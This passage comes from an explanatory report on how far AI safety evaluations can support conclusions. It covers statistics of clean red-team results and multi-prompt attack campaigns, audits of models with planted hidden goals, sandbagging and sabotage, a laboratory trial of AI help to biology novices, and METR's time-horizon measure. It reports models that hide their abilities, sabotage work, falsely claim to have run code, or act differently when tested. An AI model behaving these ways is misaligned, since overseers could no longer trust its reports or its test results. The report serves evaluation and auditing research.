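The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 520 requests the exact bound is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A model just under that bound would still produce about 570 harmful responses per 100,000 such requests.

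The bound covers only harm that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.1 per cent.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound rules out high harm rates, but it doesn't show how much less likely the model now is to be dangerous. That takes a likelihood ratio, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives for clean results. Suppose a dangerous model has a harm rate of p1 and an acceptable one has a lower rate, p0. The probability of a clean result is (1 − p1)^n for the first and (1 − p0)^n for the second, so the likelihood ratio is

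[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

A dangerous model is less likely than a safe one to produce no harmful output, so a clean result always lowers the odds of danger. If a dangerous model produces harmful output in 1 per cent of responses and a safe one in 0.5 per cent, 520 clean responses are about 0.07 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the safe one. This is strong evidence of safety, and would reduce an initial 10 per cent probability of danger to about 0.8 per cent. If the rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability would fall only from 10 per cent to 7.9 per cent.

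In the first case, a dangerous model would give about five harmful responses on average, so finding none would be surprising. In the second case, a dangerous model would give about one for every two complete runs of the test and an acceptable model about one for every four, so the most common result for both is a run with no harmful responses.

The table extends the calculation to rarer harms. In every row, the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the dangerous one.

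| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Chance that it gives 520 clean responses | Likelihood ratio of that result | Clean responses needed to divide the odds of danger by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur's paper is an unreviewed preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. The lack of review matters little for the formula, which Kaur describes as elementary and anyone can check. The harm rates are a bigger weakness, because Kaur assumed them and there are few published estimates for the most capable models.

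Changing the assumed rate for the acceptable model doesn't make the weak result strong. Even if an acceptable model never produced harm, 520 clean responses would give a ratio of 0.59 when the dangerous model's rate is 0.1 per cent, so a test of this size can't provide strong evidence about a harm that rare.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean responses when the dangerous rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent. For even rarer harms, Kaur argues that people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. The paper doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological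 weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

By the same arithmetic, a single harmful response can favour the acceptable model. If a dangerous model gives harmful responses 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.5 per cent, one harmful response in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, because a dangerous model would usually have given more. Kaur claims that for common harms a clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure", but at these rates both results favour the acceptable model. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful response at all, which is a separate question.

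All of this applies only to requests like those in the test. A clean result puts no limit on harm in use unless we know how the test requests relate to the requests users make. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Most users aren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

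### Requests that come in families

The calculations so far treat the 520 requests as independent, but test sets often contain many variations on one idea. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so ten harmless responses to variations on one request are weaker evidence than ten harmless responses to unrelated requests.

Suppose the 520 requests form 52 families of ten, and the correlation between responses within a family is 0.1. One way to handle this, which Kaur recommends, is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each family has its own harm rate and that these rates vary around an average, p. Every harmless response is then a sign that the family is one of the safer ones. After i harmless responses, the probability that the next request in the family draws a harmful one is

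9p / (9 + i)

where the 9 is (1 − 0.1) / 0.1. The probability starts at p and falls to half of p by the tenth request. Adding the ten fractions from 9/9 to 9/18 gives about 7, so when harm is rare, ten clean responses from one family count for about as much as seven independent ones. The 52 families together count for about 364. The 95 per cent upper bound rises from 0.57 per cent to 0.82 per cent.

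The loss grows with the correlation between requests in the same family. If the ten requests in each family always succeeded or failed together, the test would be only as informative as 52 independent requests, and the bound would be 5.6 per cent.

Survey researchers often use a shortcut for clustered data, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1.9, which reduces the sample size from 520 to 274 and gives an upper bound of 1.09 per cent. That bound is too pessimistic because the shortcut corrects the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no harm.

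Several responses to the same request also form a family. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published account of Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 requests. For four requests, at least one response was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of requests that can go wrong. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four requests, about half of the responses went wrong.

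### Why a skilled campaign counts once

A skilled attacker reads each response before choosing the next prompt. If the attacker has misjudged the model from the start, a hundred prompts may all fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker or a new random seed, and carrying nothing over. Counting the prompts separately would multiply the apparent evidence by the number of prompts, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

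A single campaign can still be worth a great deal. Let q1 be the probability that it succeeds against a dangerous model and q0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. These are the campaign's true-positive and false-positive rates. After n failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio has the same form as before:

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits. Each bit from a campaign that finds no harmful output halves the odds of danger. The table uses two hypothetical kinds of campaign from the paper.

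| Success against dangerous models | Success against acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |

One failed campaign of the first kind is better evidence of safety than five of the second. The second kind breaks almost every model, so when it fails, the cause is probably bad luck, whichever model it was attacking. One failure of the first kind is about as strong evidence as 4,400 clean responses to single prompts when the harm rates being compared are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

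Both kinds of attack succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models, so a red team that reports only that rate leaves readers unable to tell which kind it ran. An attack that also breaks safe models may even look more impressive. A failed attack is more informative when the gap between the attack's success rates against dangerous and safe models is larger.

To estimate q1, a red team needs a *positive control*, which is a system known to have the property in question. The team runs its procedure on the control and counts how often it succeeds. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build such systems but almost never publish the success rates. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. A positive control can also mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, because q1 will then be lower for that model than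 for the control.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Since 2025 several groups have run positive controls of this kind. They train a flaw into a model, then ask investigators who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI agents that searched for a hidden goal in one model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a team of people look for models that "sandbag", or hide their abilities during tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on models that sabotage the company's work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set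 of models for *AuditBench*, 56 models with 14 different flaws, including flattery and a secret preference for one country's interests.

| What the investigators looked for | Investigators and access | Flaws found | Acceptable models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal | One AI agent with chat, training-data search and tools for reading the model's internals | 13% of attempts | None in the game |
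| A hidden goal | Many such agents, pooling their findings | 42% of attempts | None in the game |
| Sandbagging | People, who could prompt the models and read their internals | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging | The same people, who could now also train the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage | One person working with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| One of 14 flaws | One AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of attempts | None in the set |
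| One of 14 flaws | One AI agent with the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of attempts | None in the set |

Only the searches for sandbagging and sabotage give any idea of q0, because they included acceptable models. In the other two, every model had a flaw and the agents knew they were looking for one. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent make ten guesses per attempt and counted the attempt as successful if any guess was right. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but people would soon ignore a real auditor who raised ten suspicions about every model.

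The team investigating sandbagging did badly despite having 160 person-hours for the first phase. The red team had trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also given two of the acceptable models odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, which the investigators mistook for signs of concealment. They suspected four of the five models and declared only the fifth, which was a sandbagger, fit for release.

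In the second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger they had missed in the first phase, and they caught it. But they became less suspicious of the sandbagger they had caught before, so they again identified only one of the two. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would probably have exposed the other sandbagger too, if the team had had time to try it on the right task. The training also raised the scores of some acceptable models, which would have made some false alarms hard to avoid. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from one team and so few models.

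The sabotage audit had the best result, but it was an easy case because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It also covered only five models, so an auditor who accused three at random would be right about all five one time in ten. By the same reasoning as the upper bound for clean results, an audit with a true detection rate of only 37 per cent would still catch all three saboteurs 5 per cent of the time, and one with a false-alarm rate of 78 per cent would still clear both acceptable models 5 per cent of the time.

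Treutlein and colleagues also found that the AI agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But the sabotage didn't show in its summary report or average scores, because even the acceptable models in the game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, and the few damning cases were lost among many minor ones. The human auditor found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An indicator that averages over thousands of conversations can therefore look normal even when the model openly said in a few of them that it intended to do damage.

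Detection rates also varied greatly with the flaw. Using chat alone, the agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' study detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but detected scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts on one model. Rates also varied with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where the tools that had helped most elsewhere made little difference. An audit that finds nothing is good evidence against the animal-welfare flaw but almost none against scepticism of AI regulation, so a single detection rate for the whole audit would be misleading.

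More access did not reliably help either. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent when it used a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make the model more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

Broader searches find more flaws but leave people with more to check. A second agent from Anthropic, built to hold hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that might be worrying, and a person had to read them to decide which ones were.

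### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Using these results to interpret an audit of an ordinary model means assuming that a procedure that often finds planted flaws will also often find flaws that arise in ordinary training. This assumption rests on the hypothesis that both kinds of flaw affect a model's behaviour and internal workings in similar ways. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also finds it unclear how success in auditing games carries over to real models.

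Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can leave an obvious mark in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They fed 33 such models and their originals the same web text, unrelated to the extra training, and averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original. That average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, it produced words related to cooking. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

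Planting a flaw in a model by training it on narrow examples can leave a mark that auditing tools detect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this mark, which suggests that it came from the narrowness of the examples rather than the flaw. If natural flaws leave no such mark, audits of planted flaws make the tools look better than they are. An auditor of an ordinary model may also have no earlier version to compare it with.

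In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be detected. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With tools that read the models' internals, the same quirk was still much easier to detect in some models than in others, and no planting method consistently produced the most detectable quirks. One method added the quirk during a normal stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, and those models were often among the hardest to read. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that had the quirk, the quirk usually became much harder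 still to detect.

Published detection rates can also be too low. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model, and that some tools work worse on damaged models. They took 80 published models with a planted decision rule and planted the same rules again with a method that did less damage. The published models had scored 86 per cent as well as the original on a test of conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

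Wang and colleagues then examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks from Szablewski and colleagues. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more the logit lens revealed, with a correlation of 0.76. This result covers only a few quirks in small models and doesn't prove that damage to the models caused the logit lens to fail. Together the studies show that a detection rate depends partly on how the researchers planted the flaw, and that it could be too high or too low as a result.

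The most direct test of the generalisation is to try a method on planted flaws and then on natural ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that trains a small part of the model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour faster than one that doesn't. They began with five models that misbehaved only in particular circumstances, each paired with an otherwise identical control without the flaw. Ten conventional attacks couldn't distinguish the flawed models from their controls, but the new method did so in all five pairs.

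Nobody has a flawless version of an ordinary model to compare it with, so Kane and colleagues also tried the method without one. They trained each of the five flawed models on examples of all five flaws. Four of the models learned their own flaw much more readily than the other four flaws, but the model whose flaw was leaving tasks unfinished did not.

The next experiments tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found that the openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. A large search had found no prompts that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5 per cent of its adjustable parameters were trained, the model showed the code behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as it did after full training, and did not show the other two at all. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long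 conversations, learned to do so more readily than two models without that tendency.

The study by Kane and colleagues is evidence that success on planted flaws can carry over to natural ones, but it covers only one method and two natural behaviours. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so an auditor must already suspect that behaviour. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Any study of this kind can test a tool only on natural flaws that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest.

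How much a clean audit lowers the probability of danger depends heavily on the share of dangerous models the audit catches. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable models, a figure invented for this example. If it catches 58 per cent of dangerous models, the success rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 4.9 per cent. If it catches only 22 per cent, the average on the study's hardest models, the probability falls to 8.8 per cent. No published audit has measured the rate for natural flaws, which might be higher than 58 per cent or lower than 22 per cent.

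## Biology test scores and a laboratory trial of novices

Red-team tests show whether a model will help someone do harm. To judge how useful that help would be, developers also ask models expert-level questions about laboratory work in biology and treat a high score as a sign that a model could help people make biological weapons. The linking generalisation is that models with higher scores enable novices to do more dangerous work. The causal hypothesis is that novices fail mainly because they lack expert knowledge, and that a model with this knowledge can pass it on to them.

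In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (April 2025), Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, says that a lack of access to expertise was a major reason past attempts to make bioweapons failed. This doesn't show whether a chatbot can take an expert's place, which hardly anyone had tested in a laboratory until 2026.

### A test on which virologists score badly

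Donoughe helped write the Virology Capabilities Test with colleagues at SecureBio and researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. They consulted virologists to produce questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and wanted answers that nobody could find with a search engine. A typical question describes how someone has been growing a virus and asks for the most likely cause of the problem.

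About three dozen experts took the parts of the test that matched their specialities. The table compares their average score with the scores of models from 2025 and of the latest models in May 2026. TIME reported the scores of the 2025 models, and the May 2026 scores come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% |
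| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| Latest models, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The questions are multi-select, so a computer can mark them against an answer key without the errors a model judge might make. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, but experts still averaged 22 per cent. The questions may be very hard, or experts may disagree with the key. If they often disagree, a model could beat them partly by learning the question-writers' opinions.

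The number of questions also limits the precision of the scores. Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a newer model, lists 279 questions in the full test. Of these, 172 need images, and Beam's developers used only the other 107. If a model gets 60 per cent on 107 questions, the 95 per cent interval is about 9 points either way, compared with 5 points on 322. The gap between the virologists and the 2026 models is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points between two models could be. On a related test about human pathogens, one percentage point separated the five leading models, and measuring a gap that small would take thousands of questions.

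A model may know more than it will tell users, so a high test score doesn't show how much dangerous help they can get. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological dangers, separately measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous help, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so knowledge was only a rough guide to the other two, and the correlations are themselves uncertain with only twelve models. The AI model that graded the answers also rated their usability 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than human experts did, so the study is better evidence about how models compare than about how dangerous any of them is.

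### OpenAI's "High" rating

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical capability, and switched on extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and described the rating as a precaution. Its tests had included virology questions from SecureBio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

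A high score can support little more than a company's statement that it "could not rule out" danger. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that companies used to treat scores below those of experts as evidence that a model was not dangerous. That was fairly safe, because a novice who depends on a model for knowledge gains little if the model doesn't have it. But a model that knows more than experts may still be little use to a novice, perhaps because the novice can't carry out its instructions. Once models outscored experts, the scores were no longer reassuring, but good evidence of danger required testing novices in a laboratory.

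### The trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

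The researchers gave every participant four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that the companies normally apply. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them partway through the trial. The control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group and blocked email and messaging for everyone.

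Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, registered before the trial began, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

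Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The table gives the results for the whole sequence and for each task. The counts for individual tasks follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
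|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The interval for the primary endpoint is so wide that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, six people to five. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

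The nine people who finished, four of them from the model group, still provide some evidence. If models made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and a count of exactly four would occur about 25 per cent of the time. If models doubled a novice's chance of finishing, about two finishers in three should come from the model group, and a count of four would occur about 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for doubling against no effect is therefore about 0.4, so someone who gave the two possibilities even odds before the trial should now give doubling a probability of about 29 per cent. For tripling against no effect, the ratio is about 0.16, and the probability falls from 50 to about 14 per cent.

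People had expected the success rate to roughly double with models. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, or about 21 people and 9. The researchers had planned for higher rates, 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the forecasts were too high for both groups, so part of the surprise was how hard the work is for any novice.

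### Signs of a smaller benefit

The model group had more successes at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not adjust for having tested several tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.059 usually is. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 51 of 64 in the model group grew cells successfully, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet group (P = 0.025). However, participants decided how often to attend after they had been randomly assigned, so the people who stayed in the model group may have differed from those who stayed in the internet group. The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average.

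After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. It estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI assistance raises the success rate. If 20 novices in 100 can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 in 100 could do it with AI, with an interval of about 15 to 52.

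A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but they are more consistent with a modest benefit from the model than with no benefit. Such a benefit would be largest at the start of a task, where a novice has to work out what to do.

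### Tests of novices at a computer

Most other studies of how much AI helps people with biology have not included laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice biology tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks on a computer. Scale Labs, the research arm of a US data company, ran the study with SecureBio and two universities. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with models scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, six points above the virologists.

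The test scores look much more alarming than the laboratory trial, but they are evidence about less of the hypothesis. A novice can raise a test score by copying a model's answer without being able to use it. The study shows that models can give novices correct answers, but it doesn't show what the novices could then do in a laboratory.

Anthropic has run similar trials with trained biologists. In one reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for dangerous biological work. The plans scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Before Active Site's trial, few studies had people do the physical work, and Hong and colleagues describe those studies as pilots with ten or fewer participants or as covering only short tasks. No published laboratory trial of novices appears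 to have used models from 2026.

### Why the trial found so little

One explanation is that the causal hypothesis is false because novices mainly lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by practising or by watching someone else. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Growing cells was also the task with the clearest sign that models helped.

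A reanalysis of the DNA task is further evidence that practical skill does not explain all the failures. Participants had to choose their materials and a method before starting the physical work, and they could do this entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the physical work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and transcripts. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

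If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, compared with 14 in the internet group. This is a generous estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Counts from the model group alone can't show whether models misled people more often than web pages did. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Still, it is hard to attribute a failure to poor laboratory skills if it was already certain before the physical work began.

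A trial could separate the effects of advice and skill by adding a positive control, a third group who can text a human expert. If good advice from the expert did not help novices either, better models would be unlikely to help them. If it helped a great deal, the hypothesis would be sound, and the problem would be the models' advice or how people used it.

The hypothesis might also be true for some tasks and false for others. The gain was clearest for growing cells, where participants easily got step-by-step instructions from the models. There was no gain on the DNA task, where the models often made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. However, the intervals for the two tasks, 0.97 to 1.62 and 0.42 to 1.69, overlap so much that the true effects could be the same. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants' reasoning ability, earlier experience of biology or earlier use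 of AI changed how much the models helped, but they could check this only for growing cells.

Trained biologists are the most obvious group for whom the result could differ, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's results with written plans make it plausible that models would help them. Testing this would take a laboratory trial that randomly assigns models to people at several levels of training, with enough people at each level to compare the gains. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder, partly because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

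Perhaps the models could have provided enough information, but participants failed to elicit it. Participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although well over half of the questions in the virology test include one. Novices with models score far below the best models alone, 28 per cent against 55 to 61, though part of that gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones.

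However, participants who used models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those in difficulty may have asked for help more often. The transcripts suggest that both the models and the participants contributed to the problems. Rodriguez and colleagues found serious errors in the models' advice, and also that mid-2025 models performed badly when prompts were poorly written. To measure how much prompting matters, researchers could give everyone the same model and randomly assign half of them to several weeks of coaching in its use, or to software that asks for photographs and missing details.

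The evidence is clearest that the endpoint was too hard for the trial to reveal anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The primary result should therefore change people's minds much less than a null result from a well-powered trial would, although the low power doesn't show that there was an effect to miss.

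A larger trial could fix this. It would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as the researchers had, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, according to the method they used to plan their trial. It would need only about 90 people in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. More time in the laboratory might also help by letting more people in both groups finish.

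Later models may be more useful to novices than those in the trial. Higher test scores can't establish this, because the trial cast doubt on whether scores predict usefulness. The trial's transcripts provide more independent evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed them and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with poor prompts. The reanalysis came from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, and SecureBio has some stake in the answer because it also helped to write the virology test. Correct advice is also only an intermediate result until someone has followed it successfully.

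To find out whether later models differ, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with three groups, one using only the internet, one using a mid-2025 model and one using a current model. If the current model helped and the mid-2025 one did not, the difference would have to come from the model, since everything else would be the same. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the virology test, and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Time is a greater difficulty than money, because the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. METR proposes running about two such trials a year and using each one to check what results on the quicker tests mean for the models that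 follow.

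## Task length as an indicator of autonomous capability

METR is better known for a quicker test, which estimates how much work a model can do without help. The result is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The linking generalisation is that models with longer horizons can do more harm on their own, or do more to speed up AI research. The causal hypothesis is that any large project, harmful or not, contains long stretches of work in which each step depends on earlier ones, and that models have needed people mainly because they couldn't complete those stretches alone.

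In November 2025 METR used the horizon in this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged that the model added little risk of automating AI research or of "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. The wide interval hardly affected this judgment, because even 350 minutes is short compared with a research project.

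Critics of the horizon often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that the number is imprecise, that the tasks differ from real work, and that longer horizons don't speed up research.

### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025. The current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

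METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

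The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

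The same curve gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), this is about 1.2 hours. So someone who needs dependable work may be unable to delegate even a two-hour task to this model.

Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon also does not measure how long a model spends working. A model does not have a 50% chance of success at every task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

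### Why the number is imprecise

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve each time. It reports the middle 95 per cent of the results as its interval. The table gives three estimates from the January revision by METR (2026) and one that METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she described the newest estimates as much noisier than those of 2025.

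| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
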